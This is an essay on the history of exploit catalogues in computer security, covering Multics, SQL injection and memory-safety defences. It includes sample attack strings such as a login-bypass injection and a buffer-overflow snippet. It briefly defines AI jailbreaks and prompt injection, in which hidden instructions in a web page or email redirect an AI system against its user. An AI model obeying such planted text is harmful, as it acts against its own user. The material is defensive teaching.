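# When Cataloguing Exploits Advances a Security Field and When It Stalls: From SQL Injection to AI Jailbreaks

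## What an exploit catalogue is and what it can give a field

Computer security is the practice of stopping people from making computers do what their designers and owners meant to forbid. Much of the research consists of attacks. A researcher finds a flaw in a program or processor, builds an attack that uses it and publishes the result, often after warning the manufacturer, who then issues a patch (a small change to the code that stops the attack). Over the years, the published attacks on one kind of system form an exploit catalogue, even if no one organizes them.

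Some fields have gained much more from their exploit catalogues than others. In some, engineers changed a design and ended a whole family of attacks at once, while in others each patch worked only until somebody altered the attack slightly, a pattern called repeated patching. Researchers now publish many attacks on AI chatbots and assistants, and it is not obvious which pattern that work will follow. We can compare it with the histories of four other security problems: SQL injection, in which attackers slip commands to a database through a web form; memory errors in programs written in languages such as C; flaws in the way processors work ahead of the program they are running; and doctored inputs that fool machine-learning models.

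### The terms, with a shop's search box

An online shop's program might paste whatever a customer types into the search box, such as "blue shoes", into a command that it sends to the database. The designers meant the customer to choose only what to search for, but the database receives one string of text, with no reliable mark of where the shop's command ends and the customer's words begin. A customer who types fragments of SQL, the database's command language, can therefore change the command and perhaps read other customers' addresses. This attack is called SQL injection.

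The pasting is the vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its designers meant to forbid. A line of text that brings up the addresses is an exploit, a working attack that uses the vulnerability. A variant is the same line respelled so that it looks different but still depends on the pasting. A vulnerability class is all the vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, which here means the flaw in every program, at any shop or bank, that pastes a stranger's text into a command.

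If the shop rejects searches that contain phrases from past attacks, it is using a mitigation, which makes exploits harder or rarer but leaves the flaw in place. The shop could instead write down a security property, a statement of what must never happen that mentions no particular attack, such as "nothing a customer types may change which command the database runs." It would then need an enforcement point, a place in the system that checks or guarantees the property. If the program sends the command and the customer's words to the database separately, and the database never treats the words as a command, the shop has a structural fix, which blocks the whole class of exploits, including variants nobody has found yet. A fix is structural only with respect to a stated property, so this one does not stop a customer who guesses someone else's password.

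Machine learning has its own kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model misjudge them. For instance, small changes to a photograph's pixels can make a model mislabel an object it had labelled correctly.

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce content its developers trained or configured it to refuse. The attacker is the person typing, and the target is the set of rules the developers gave the model.

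In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. Typically a third party is attacking the user, who may only have asked for a summary of the page, whereas in a jailbreak the user tries to get the model to break its rules.

### The complaint about fixing flaws one at a time

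Security experts already doubted patching in the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer, which would have to keep secret files from a hostile user who could write programs for it. The panel it commissioned concluded in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) that patching known faults in existing systems, without a better technical foundation, was "futile" for that purpose. The panel distinguished patching from rebuilding selected parts of a system, which it thought worth investigating.

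The panel's best evidence was a single case. A team broke into a large system as an exercise, and the owner and manufacturer then made more than 250 changes to the operating system. The repairs and testing took 10 to 15 person-years over six months. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of effort. The panel also estimated what each level of repair would cost the owner and what getting past it would cost an attacker.

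| State of the system | Cost to the owner | Cost to break in |
|---|---|---|
| As delivered | nothing | $3,000 |
| Known flaws repaired | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Selected parts rebuilt | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesigned from scratch | $10 million | "blocked" |

These are rough guesses, and the last row is a forecast about a kind of system that the panel was asking the Air Force to fund. The second row seems to overstate how much repairing flaws helps, since it allows an attacker up to three months to find a new one. The third row counts against dismissing all partial measures, because on the panel's own figures, rebuilding some parts would raise the attacker's costs more than thirtyfold.

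The panel wanted a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a user's program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. Anderson required that nobody can tamper with the mechanism, that the system invokes it every time, and that it is small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system failed the last two requirements. It suspended its memory checks while the operating system worked on a user's behalf, and it ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse. Both criticisms follow from the property the system was supposed to have and don't depend on an exploit.

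Two Air Force officers also spent over a year examining Multics, a shared operating system conceived in 1965 with security as a main goal. In *Multics Security Evaluation*, Karger and Schell (1974) judged it much better designed than its contemporaries but still unfit for a setting where some users might be hostile. Like the panel, they held that "patches" and "add-ons" could not fix the weakness of existing systems.

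The Multics maintainers at MIT read the evidence differently. *Multics Security Holes List, Revision 6* (Saltzer and Hunt, 1974) described each known flaw, its remedy and the state of repairs. In his covering letter, Saltzer attributed all the flaws to "relatively simple implementation goofs" or local slips in design. Some of the entries contradict him. The linker, a program that joins separately written pieces of code, ran in the most privileged part of the system and had to interpret data that users had constructed. The maintainers had fixed every known bug of this kind but could not be sure they had found them all, so they planned to move the linker out of the privileged area to limit the harm its errors could do.

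Another entry shows how some code can bypass a structural fix. According to Multicians, a website about the history of Multics, the hardware of the newer Honeywell 6180 automatically checked the arguments that programs passed to one another. But Saltzer and Hunt recorded that older versions of the compiler copied pointers (stored memory addresses) in a way that defeated this check, and that over 20% of the most privileged procedures still came from an old version.

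Marcus Ranum, a firewall designer, gave the complaint its best-known wording in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), where he called the habit of listing every known bad thing and blocking it "enumerating badness". A typical antivirus package then recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his own machine. He argued that it would be far easier to list the 30 and block everything else. His signs of the problem were a product that needs regular updates to its list and a product that lets through a worm it has not seen before.

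He criticized "penetrate and patch" just as harshly. If it worked, he wrote, Internet Explorer would have run out of security bugs after ten years of two or three a month. This inference is weak because developers keep adding code to a browser, and new code can keep producing bugs even if the patches to old code work. His comparison with the mail programs Postfix and qmail, whose designers divided them into compartments and which had very few bugs, is more convincing, though he gave no figures. Listing the good is also practical only when the list is short. A computer may have 30 legitimate programs, but nobody can write down every legitimate search for shoes, let alone every legitimate question to a chatbot.

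Errata Security's *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008) defended the practice as essential and objected that people kept citing Ranum's essay as the last word against penetration testing. Karger and Schell, who had evaluated Multics, took a position somewhere between the two. Their retrospective, *Thirty Years Later* (2002), accepted that authorised break-ins can identify some classes of vulnerability for repair, but objected to treating a team's failure to break in as evidence that a system is safe.

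### Four things a catalogue can supply

The Multics evaluation was itself a collection of exploits, made to prove that the danger was real. The Air Force had proposed a project to improve the system's security, and Honeywell had declined, saying Multics was already secure enough. Karger and Schell bought computer time at MIT and at Honeywell's site in Phoenix, as other customers could, and broke in without privileged accounts. They also planted a trap door (a concealed way in, which they had made harmless) in the development system at MIT, and confirmed that Honeywell then delivered it to the Pentagon. The published report hinted at the trap door, but no one found it for about a year.

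An exploit supplies this kind of proof when it works on a system people use, with no more access than a real attacker would have, and others can repeat it. One such exploit is enough, and further exploits of the same flaw add almost nothing to the proof.

Collecting more exploits does help with finding a shared cause, because attacks that look unrelated may depend on the same mistake. The MIT list sorted flaws by their consequences, such as disclosure of information or denial of service, which helps an operator decide what to worry about but gives an engineer little idea of what to change. Its compilers did notice that two entries were alike because in both, the system used a number supplied by a user as a position in a table without properly checking it. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, went much further for memory errors. It traced a large and varied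 set of attacks back to the misuse of an invalid pointer, then mapped the steps that follow and the policy that would block each one. A catalogue has yielded a shared cause when someone can name a single flaw whose removal also stops attacks that weren't used to identify it, not merely when exploits that look alike have been grouped together.

A catalogue also gives engineers a test set for their defences. The test is useful only if they did not tune the defence to the same attacks, and if it distinguishes defences that later hold from those that later fail. Old exploits are rarely enough, since a blocklist built from the catalogue will stop all of them. The tester has to add adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence. Even then, as Anderson put it, a team that breaks in reveals a flaw, but its failure to break in does not show whether the system is secure.

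Published exploits can also push builders to adopt structural fixes, which tend to slow systems down, break compatibility or take years of engineering. Szekeres and colleagues observed that only protections with tolerable performance overhead get deployed. The pressure has worked when a builder accepts a drawback it had earlier refused, and by that standard the Multics evaluation half succeeded. Honeywell added security enhancements and shipped them to every customer, and in 1985 the system earned a B2 rating on a US government scale that ran up to A1. A more ambitious project would have rebuilt Multics around a small core that engineers could verify, but the Air Force ended its computer security work in 1976, including that project, and nobody ever carried out the rebuilding.

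How much pressure a catalogue creates for better design depends on who can see it. Saltzer sent out the MIT list in personally labelled copies and asked recipients not to reproduce it, so that engineers could repair the holes on a schedule instead of in a rush. Karger and Schell complained that managers who concealed successful break-ins did nothing to deter a sophisticated attacker and could delay a proper solution. A private list works well enough for scheduling repairs, but it gives customers no reason to demand a better design.

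### What counts as advance and as stall

In this report, a field advances when new systems contain fewer flaws of a given class than earlier ones did, and when defences stop variants that nobody had seen when engineers built those defences. It stalls when attacks keep appearing and neither happens.

The number of papers can rise whether a field is advancing or stalling. More people may be looking for exploits, or a small change to an old attack may be enough to get published. One post on ICLR Blogposts, a site for essays on machine learning, alleges roughly the latter about jailbreak papers. Counting patches is no better, because the 250 changes in Anderson's example would have looked like a productive half-year.

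Both tests require care. People find more flaws in a system when they look harder, so a comparison of old and new systems is fair only if both have had similar scrutiny. In the test on unseen variants, the defence must predate the attack, and the attacker must have had a chance to study the defence. Stopping a hundred rewordings of a known exploit in a laboratory is a much weaker result.

A stalled field can still protect people by making attacks harder. Neither test measures this, though it may be all that a particular owner needs.

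A field can stall even when people know the remedy. In 2002, Karger and Schell looked back over almost thirty years and found few if any fundamentally new vulnerabilities. They also found that most products lacked even the protections Multics had offered. By then, engineers had built working systems around small security cores. Vendors said the market would not pay for that level of assurance, while customers said no mainstream vendor had ever offered it.

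## SQL injection: separating commands from data

The shop's search box was open to SQL injection because the program pasted a customer's words into a database command. A login form shows what the database does with pasted text, and why the same text is harmless when it is sent separately from the command.

### One login query, built two ways

Suppose a site checks a login by looking in its table of accounts for a row where both the name and the password match. (A real site should store passwords in scrambled form, which the textbook example ignores.) When Alice types her name and the password "tulip", the program joins her words to the programmer's and sends the database one string:

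```
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name='alice' AND password='tulip'
```

The database parses this string, working out its grammatical structure as a tree. A SELECT command sits at the top, with a condition below it made of two comparisons joined by AND. Alice's name and password each fill one position in the tree, and the parser uses the quotation marks to find where each begins and ends.

Now somebody who doesn't know the password types `' OR 'a'='a` instead. The program joins the pieces exactly as before:

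```
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name='alice' AND password='' OR 'a'='a'
```

The visitor's first quotation mark closes the password, leaving it empty. The rest of the visitor's text becomes part of the command and gives the tree an OR branch that the programmer never wrote. SQL applies AND before OR, so a row matches if its name is alice and its password is empty, or if "a" equals "a". Since "a" always equals "a", every row matches, and a program that only checks whether the database returned anything will let the visitor in.

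In a parameterised query, also called a prepared statement, the program first sends the command with placeholders where the visitor's words will go:

```
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name=? AND password=?
```

The database parses this into a fixed tree, with two comparisons joined by AND. The program then sends the name and the password separately, and the database binds each one to its placeholder. Because `' OR 'a'='a` arrives after parsing, the database compares it as text with Alice's stored password and returns nothing unless her password is that exact string.

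### Escaping and blocklists

*NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), published in December 1998 in the online hacker magazine *Phrack*, was an early public description of the attack. It showed that Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 would run two commands sent in one string, so a visitor to a website could add a command to the site's own. By rain.forest.puppy's account, a colleague reported this to Microsoft, which answered that it was not a problem.

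One of the two Microsoft web technologies he examined already had a partial defence. It doubled each single quotation mark in the visitor's text, because SQL treats a doubled mark as an ordinary character rather than the end of the text. This technique, called escaping, would have stopped the login attack above. But programmers write numbers in SQL without quotation marks, so where a query expected a phone number, a visitor could type digits followed by a command without using a quotation mark that would be doubled. The other technology, Active Server Pages (ASP), did no escaping.

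Su and Wassermann were still explaining the numeric gap in 2006. *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* uses the example of a shop's page that retrieves a customer's saved credit cards. The code escapes quotation marks, but the card type is a number, which isn't enclosed in quotation marks, so a visitor can add an always-true condition after it and get every card number in the database.

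A programmer can close this gap by rejecting anything but digits in a numeric field, as rain.forest.puppy advised. That does not prevent what *A Classification of SQL Injection Attacks and Countermeasures*, by Halfond, Viegas and Orso, calls second-order injection. In the paper's example, a visitor registers under the username `admin'--`. The site escapes the quotation mark correctly, and the database stores the name as typed. Later the visitor changes their password. The site's code treats the stored name as safe and pastes it into a new command without escaping it again. The quotation mark now ends the name after "admin", the two hyphens turn the rest of the line into a comment, and the site changes the administrator's password.

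Other sites used blocklists, which reject text containing SQL keywords such as SELECT or characters such as the single quotation mark. These also reject names like O'Brian and ordinary sentences containing "from" or "where", and they still miss attacks. Halfond and colleagues describe attackers writing a command as hexadecimal codes, which the database converts back into letters but the filter doesn't. Each layer of an application may decode text differently, so a filter's developer would have to anticipate every layer's rules.

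These defences share the weakness that they inspect or alter a piece of text on its own, while the danger depends on how the database parses the complete command that the program builds.

### Two ways of organising the attacks

By 2006 there were enough published attacks to need sorting. Halfond and colleagues divided them into seven types, mostly by technique. The login attack belongs to the type that uses always-true conditions. Another type adds results from a second table, such as one holding card numbers. In a third, the attacker gets no visible output, so they ask the database yes-or-no questions and work out the answers from whether the page changes or how long it takes to load. Researchers had extracted about one byte per second that way.

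They then compared 17 proposed defences with these attack types. They could not obtain implementations of most of the defences, so they judged them by analysis rather than by running attacks. Of the nine designed to detect attacks, only three fully handled disguised encodings, and those three interpreted each query with the same kind of parser the database uses. None of the nine fully stopped attacks on stored procedures, which are routines kept inside the database.

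The survey was useful for choosing between defences, but its diagnosis was misleading. Halfond and colleagues named "insufficient input validation" as the root cause. They listed stored procedures and prepared statements among the "pseudo-remedies" because a stored procedure can take a visitor's text as a parameter, paste it into a string and run the string as a command, which recreates the original flaw inside the database. The fault is again the pasting, but a developer who followed the diagnosis would have gone on improving filters. Halfond and colleagues were more favourable to two experimental interfaces that built queries without joining strings, though they objected that programmers would have to learn them and that they did nothing for existing code.

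Su and Wassermann looked for what the attacks had in common. In their definition, a program builds a query out of fixed strings and visitors' inputs, possibly after filtering the inputs. The query is an attack if it meets two conditions:

- the database can parse it;
- at least one input does not form a complete unit of a permitted kind in the resulting tree.

"Tulip" passes because a single node of the tree covers exactly that word, while `' OR 'a'='a` fails because its pieces belong to different branches. The programmer decides which kinds of unit to permit. These might be only names and numbers, or whole conditions if the site lets people save searches.

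This is a security property in the sense used earlier, since it refers to no keyword, quotation mark or encoding. It also explains why parameterised queries work. If the database fixes the tree before the input arrives, the input cannot change the tree.

Su and Wassermann built SQLCheck to enforce the property on programs that still built queries by pasting strings together. The program surrounds each input with secret markers, and SQLCheck parses the query with a modified grammar that allows markers only around a complete permitted unit. If parsing fails, SQLCheck blocks the query. Otherwise it removes the markers and passes the query on. They proved that this method lets through exactly the valid queries that are not attacks under their definition.

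They also tested SQLCheck on five web applications, each in two programming languages. In each language it stopped all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests, taking about three milliseconds per query. The proof is stronger evidence than the test because, as they acknowledged, nobody had written those attacks to defeat SQLCheck. They also acknowledged that an attacker could find the markers in their first version by trying every possibility, and they proposed a fix. The proof does not cover input that the programmer forgot to mark.

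### The remedy was older than most of the attacks

Su and Wassermann listed placeholders, under the name "bind variables", among existing techniques. The 1998 article had already recommended much the same thing. After explaining how to escape quotation marks and check numbers, rain.forest.puppy wrote that it was "best of all" to keep raw SQL out of web applications, call stored procedures and pass the visitor's text to them as parameters.

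So the remedy existed for the database he was attacking when he published the attack, but not for every database. CISA and FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), a US government alert, dates prepared statements in MySQL, a widely used free database, to a test release of June 2004. Before then, a MySQL programmer could not have the database itself parse a command first and accept the values afterwards.

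The exploit catalogue's main contribution was therefore to show that the easier measures failed, not to discover the fix. In 1998 even rain.forest.puppy thought that putting text in quotation marks and doubling any marks inside it "protects everything", apart from numbers, which needed their own check. An engineer could reasonably have concluded that careful escaping was as good as parameters and less work. Second-order attacks and disguised encodings made that view much harder to defend, and by 2024 CISA and the FBI were calling input sanitization "brittle" and easy to bypass.

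The catalogue helped in two smaller ways. It gave Su and Wassermann known attacks to check their definition against, and they noted that their distinction held for every legitimate and malicious query they had seen. It also supplied the attacks in their test, which came from published advisories and similar sources.

Parameterised queries stop variants that nobody had seen when engineers built the defence. Yes-or-no attacks, for example, need to add a condition to the command. They fail against a query that binds all visitor-supplied text to placeholders, even one written before anyone had described such attacks.

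### Why deployment took more than a decade

Many programmers did not know about the problem. In *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, an early guide to mapping a database from its error messages, Litchfield blamed the flaw's frequency on "a lack of understanding, or even a complete ignorance". rain.forest.puppy broke into the security website Packet Storm through its discussion software, and his advisory *How I hacked PacketStorm* (2000) included a long explanation of SQL attacks for readers unfamiliar with them.

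Developers who knew the advice still had to follow it at every query. An application might contain hundreds of queries, and a single one with user input pasted into it leaves the application open to attack. Halfond and colleagues found that many vulnerabilities in real applications came from developers who tried to check input but missed a place or checked it badly. Revising old code was also extremely laborious.

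Placeholders are also limited because they can stand for values, such as a name or a price, but not for parts of the command itself. When a visitor chooses which column to sort a table by, that choice becomes part of the command, so programmers are tempted to paste it in. In February 2026, GCVE, a public vulnerability database, published a critical flaw of this kind in the sorting clause of FacturaScripts, an accounting program. The safe method is to compare the visitor's choice with a list of allowed columns and insert the program's own copy of the name. Ranum's advice to list what is good works here because a table has a limited number of columns.

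The larger change was to stop relying on programmers to remember placeholders. Popular web frameworks began to generate the SQL themselves and to use placeholders unless a programmer deliberately went around them. Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, and his colleagues promoted a stricter design, in which the database interface accepts only a special type of query text instead of ordinary strings. Programmers can normally create this type only from text written in the program's source code or by joining pieces that already have that type. A visitor's input arrives while the program is running, so it cannot become part of the command and has to go through a placeholder. A programmer who tries to paste it into the command gets an error before the program runs.

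This also deals with the forgotten input that SQLCheck could not cover, because the check applies to every call to the interface. Some programs need to build unusual queries, but reviewers can concentrate on those instead of reading every query in the company. CISA and the FBI now recommend the same general approach, with libraries that are secure by default and automatic checks when programmers submit code.

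How much of the improvement came from defaults is hard to measure. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C puts the peak of the attacks at around 2010 and says that a decade of breaches then led to "better defaults and better approaches", but he gives no figures. The dates are consistent with defaults having helped, because by 2010 the advice to use parameters had been public for about twelve years and, by his account, few sites had dealt with the problem.

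### Rare on websites, second on the list

The same article mainly argues that prompt injection may never have as complete a remedy as SQL injection. In it, David C writes that SQL injection is "now rarely seen in websites". Yet that same month SQL injection ranked second in the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third a year earlier. The list comes from MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a standard classification of software flaws.

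The two statements are about different things. MITRE's ranking is based on CVE records, which are public descriptions of vulnerabilities in particular products. A flaw in an add-on with few users can get a record, just as one in a major database can, but a flaw in the private code of one company's website usually doesn't. GCVE lists more than 28,000 SQL injection vulnerabilities, including a December 2025 entry for a WordPress plugin that connects a contact form to a marketing service. Such a list can keep growing while the share of websites with SQL injection flaws falls.

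The yearly increase is also hard to interpret. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), SQL injection records rose by almost 1,000, but counts rose for most kinds of flaw because there were more records overall and more of them were classified.

SQL injection ranks lower in figures on actual attacks. MITRE's list links four SQL injection records to CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It links 20 records for a related flaw, in which attackers slip commands to the operating system, even though that flaw ranks only ninth on the list. SQL injection is also missing from the ten most exploited types that MITRE (2025) identified.

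A single flaw in a popular product can still do enormous damage. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used SQL injection to steal data through MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites the security company Emsisoft, which counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million affected people. Progress, which makes MOVEit, patched three critical vulnerabilities in just over two weeks.

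That campaign prompted the March 2024 alert, in which CISA and the FBI urged executives at software manufacturers to have their code formally reviewed and to eliminate SQL injection flaws as a class. They pointed out that others had been calling such flaws "unforgivable" since at least 2007.

Attackers have kept finding SQL injection flaws in products since then. Thrunt's *Advantive VeraCore SQL Injection Vulnerability*, a copy of CISA's entry, records that the agency added a flaw in VeraCore, a business program, to its catalogue in March 2025. The flaw was in an ASP page, a type that rain.forest.puppy had shown in 1998 to be open to the attack.

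CISA's review of fiscal years 2024 and 2025 also suggests that SQL injection remains a problem. Oligo Security, which sells security software, reports that the agency named SQL injection as one of six main drivers of real break-ins. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports the review's finding that 41.5% of entries in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities involve types of flaw that have been on MITRE's list nearly every year since 2019. That figure covers several types of flaw, so it doesn't show how common SQL injection is on its own.

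David C's remark is most believable for websites built with modern frameworks, and much less convincing for old business software and small plugins, whose makers can still build queries by pasting strings together. Zorz reports that CISA attributes the survival of such flaws to the culture of software companies, not to an unsolved technical problem.

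## Memory safety: from blocking exploits to excluding the error

SQL injection had a remedy that was easy to adopt and, for some databases, available from the start, but memory errors had no such remedy. These errors arise mainly in C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and web browsers, and for decades the known ways of excluding them from C programs made those programs far too slow. Engineers therefore tried to make the errors harder to exploit, and attackers kept finding ways around each measure.

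### Two ways to misuse memory

A C program reaches its data through pointers, and the language leaves it to the programmer to make sure that each pointer holds an address the program may still use. A spatial error is a read or write outside the object that the pointer should refer to:

```
char name[8];          /* room for eight characters */
char is_admin = 0;     /* suppose this sits right after name */
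strcpy(name, typed);   /* copies everything the visitor typed */
```

If a visitor types "alexandra", the first eight letters fill `name` and the ninth lands in `is_admin`. C counts any nonzero value as true, so the program treats the visitor as an administrator. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and people arguing about AI jailbreaks sometimes cite it as a precedent.

A temporal error is the use of memory after the program has given it back:

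```
char *note = malloc(32);   /* borrow 32 bytes */
free(note);                /* return them */
printf("%s", note);        /* read them anyway */
```

The pointer `note` still holds the old address. If another part of the program has since reused that memory to store a password, the last line prints the password.

### Each mitigation and the way around it

The classic attack overflows a buffer on the stack. The stack holds a function's local variables close to its return address, the place in the code where the processor should continue when the function ends. The attacker sends machine instructions as input and makes the input long enough to overwrite the return address, so that the processor jumps to those instructions. In November 1996 *Phrack*, which later published the early article on SQL injection, ran a guide to this attack called "Smashing the stack for fun and profit".

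In 1998 a compiler extension called StackGuard added a canary, a secret value placed between the local variables and the return address. An overflow that reaches the return address must overwrite the canary first, and the program checks the canary before the function returns. This check blocked the jump but did not prevent the overflow. Attackers could still use an indexing error to write directly to the return address, bypassing the canary, or corrupt a function pointer, another stored code address that the canary did not protect.

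Non-executable memory blocked the last stage of the attack because the processor does not run anything stored in areas marked as data, including instructions that arrive as input. But attackers could reuse code already in the program. By December 2001, *Phrack* was describing advanced ways to redirect a program into its own library functions. In 2007, Hovav Shacham showed how to chain together short fragments of existing code that each end in a return instruction. A large library usually contains enough fragments to perform any computation.

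To reuse a program's code, an attacker must know where it is in memory. Address randomisation, which the PaX project described in 2001, loads the parts of a program at different places each time it runs, so the attacker can't supply a working address. The defence fails if any memory error lets the attacker read an address from the running program. Browsers made that easy because they run scripts from web pages, and a script can read the address and then finish building the exploit while the browser is still running. Szekeres and colleagues listed six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that beat both randomisation and non-executable memory, on targets that included Firefox and Internet Explorer.

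Control-flow integrity, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2005, checks each jump whose destination the program looks up in memory. If the source code does not allow that destination, the program halts. The check is approximate because a function called from a hundred places may return to any of them, unless the program also keeps a protected second copy of its return addresses.

Even a perfect check of jumps would not have stopped "alexandra", because her overflow changes ordinary data and the program then takes a path that its source code allows. In 2005, the same year as the first paper on control-flow integrity, Chen and colleagues argued that such data-only attacks were a realistic threat. Hu and colleagues later showed that an attacker could perform arbitrary computations this way in real programs.

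### The two steps that every exploit shares

Szekeres and colleagues describe these attacks as a sequence of up to six steps. The table shows a defence for each step and the average slowdown its developers reported.

| Step | What the attacker does | A defence at that point | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Makes a pointer invalid, then gets the program to use it | Full memory safety added to C (SoftBound with CETS) | 116% |
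| 3 | Corrupts or leaks something in memory | Limits on where each instruction may write (WIT) | 10% |
| 4 | Supplies a value that works, such as a code address | Address randomisation | 0–10% |
| 5 | Gets the program to jump to the corrupted address | Canaries; control-flow integrity | 0%; 16% |
| 6 | Runs injected or existing code | Non-executable memory (injected code only) | 0% |

The slowdowns come from different machines and test programs, so they are only rough guides.

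Every exploit has to make a pointer invalid and then use it. After this second step, attacks take different routes. A leak is complete once the program has sent out the stolen data, and a data-only attack never corrupts a code address. A defence that reliably prevents either of the first two steps stops all of these attacks. The security property for the whole class is therefore that a program never uses a pointer outside the bounds or the lifetime of the object it refers to.

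Engineers knew how to enforce much of this property in C, but the checks slowed programs down. In 1997 Jones and Kelly published a modified compiler that checked bounds, and programs compiled with it ran 11 to 12 times slower. SoftBound, from 2009, records the lowest and highest valid address for every pointer and checks them at each use, which cut the average slowdown to 67%. Its companion CETS also records whether the object still exists. With both, a program takes more than twice as long to run. Szekeres and colleagues estimated that industry would usually tolerate a slowdown of at most about 10%.

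Compatibility was a second obstacle. If a program passes a pointer to a library compiled without SoftBound, and the library changes the pointer, the record of its bounds is out of date. The next legitimate use can set off a false alarm and stop the program.

The paper acknowledged that the most obvious solution was to rewrite vulnerable programs in safe languages, but called this "unrealistic" because billions of lines of C and C++ already existed and operating systems need low-level control of the machine. It also called adding new hardware features "unrealistic". It recommended stronger checks on data and on jumps, which would have left the errors in place.

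### Defences that depend on their surroundings

A mitigation can also fail without a new attack, because somebody uses it in a setting its designers did not have in mind. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert (2026) call this fragility in *On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*. They replaced the sequence of steps in an attack with a graph. Each point is something an attacker can do or know, such as writing to memory or knowing where code is, and each arrow is an action that leads from one point to another. A defence removes some arrows. Their software starts with an attacker who can only send input to a program that uses memory normally. It then follows the remaining arrows and reports whether the attacker can reach a goal such as running arbitrary code.

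They mapped 40 defences onto the graph, and the ones that enforce memory safety mostly achieved what they promised. An exception was a faster mode of SoftBound that checks only writes, on the assumption that reads cannot corrupt memory. But a bad read can fetch the wrong value, and if the program uses that value as a pointer, the attacker can bypass the defence. The software found all four known attacks on this mode. Szekeres and colleagues had described corruption through reads in 2013, but Jacobs and colleagues point out that researchers working on write-only checks overlooked it.

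Randomisation did worse. Several designs shuffled a program's code finely to hide the useful fragments from attackers, but they failed once an attacker could read the code. Making the code unreadable helped, but the program's data still contained the addresses of functions, and an attacker who obtained one could call the whole function. Researchers say they took more than a decade to establish that randomising code could not by itself stop code reuse.

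They also considered graphics processors (GPUs), which run much of today's machine learning and have neither non-executable data nor write-protected code. Every defence against hijacked jumps became fragile there, because an attacker could overwrite the program's code without redirecting a jump. The defences that enforce memory safety were unaffected.

Jacobs and colleagues built the graph from published attacks, so the fact that it rediscovers them is weak evidence for the method. The analysis of new settings is more useful, but it covers only design flaws, so a defence that removes an arrow on paper may not fully remove it in practice. Jacobs and colleagues also accept that no such graph can include every attack.

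### A safe language for systems code

Older safe languages such as Java check array bounds and use a garbage collector, which reclaims memory the program no longer needs. The programmer never frees memory by hand, so temporal errors of the kind shown above can't occur. But the collector uses processor time and may interrupt the program at awkward moments, which is a serious drawback in the core of an operating system.

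Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, avoids the collector by having the compiler determine when to free memory. Every value has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program may borrow a reference to the value, but the compiler rejects the program if a reference could outlive what it refers to. It therefore rejects the Rust equivalent of printing `note` after freeing it. The compiler can't always predict array positions, so the program checks those as it runs and stops if one is out of bounds.

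*Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026), which compares Rust with protections added to C, describes the slowdown from Rust's checks as often negligible. It also found that a combination of some of the best protections for C covered only five of six categories of memory error.

Rust also has to let programmers do things the compiler can't verify, such as controlling a device or calling a C library. They put such code in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the compiler permits some operations it would otherwise reject. As with the database interface that Kern promoted at Google, reviewers can concentrate on the exceptions.

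### What happened in Android

Around 2019 the team behind Android, Google's phone operating system, began writing new code in memory-safe languages. It left most of the old code alone except to fix bugs. Google reported in September 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep, a Google engineer, reported in *Rust in Android* (2025) that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time.

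The number of memory errors also fell, so their smaller share was not merely the result of other flaws becoming more common. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 for 2019, and Google projected 36 for 2024 from the 27 it had counted by September. Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages then.

Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities decay as people find and fix flaws in code that has been in use for a while, so most of the remaining flaws are in new or recently changed code. If the time a flaw survives follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2.5 years, the fraction left after *t* years is e^(−t/2.5). After five years, this fraction is e^(−2), or about 0.135, so the code has about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than when it was new.

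Suppose a team writes a million lines of code containing 1,000 memory flaws. If nobody adds new ones, about 135 would remain after five years and 18 after ten. The team can achieve this decline by switching to a memory-safe language for new code. If it keeps writing unsafe code, it adds flaws as fast as it removes them.

The 2.5-year mean lifetime comes from Android and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. A 2022 study of open-source projects found longer lifetimes, which imply that new code has only 3.4 times the flaw density of five-year-old code. That corresponds to a mean lifetime of about four years, so the same team would still have nearly 300 flaws after five years. Both means include only flaws that somebody eventually found, and AI systems that search old code for bugs could find many that nobody has found yet.

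Google simulated the policy for a codebase that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to move its new code to safe languages. In the simulation, vulnerabilities fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing for a time. Android did better than the simulation. Google thinks this may be because it was also making its C and C++ code safer.

Rust cannot account for the whole decline. Google had added very little Rust to Android compared with C++ when it first reported the fall in 2022. Android also contains Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe, and the team was also improving its old code. The figures are better evidence for preventing new memory errors at the source than for any one language.

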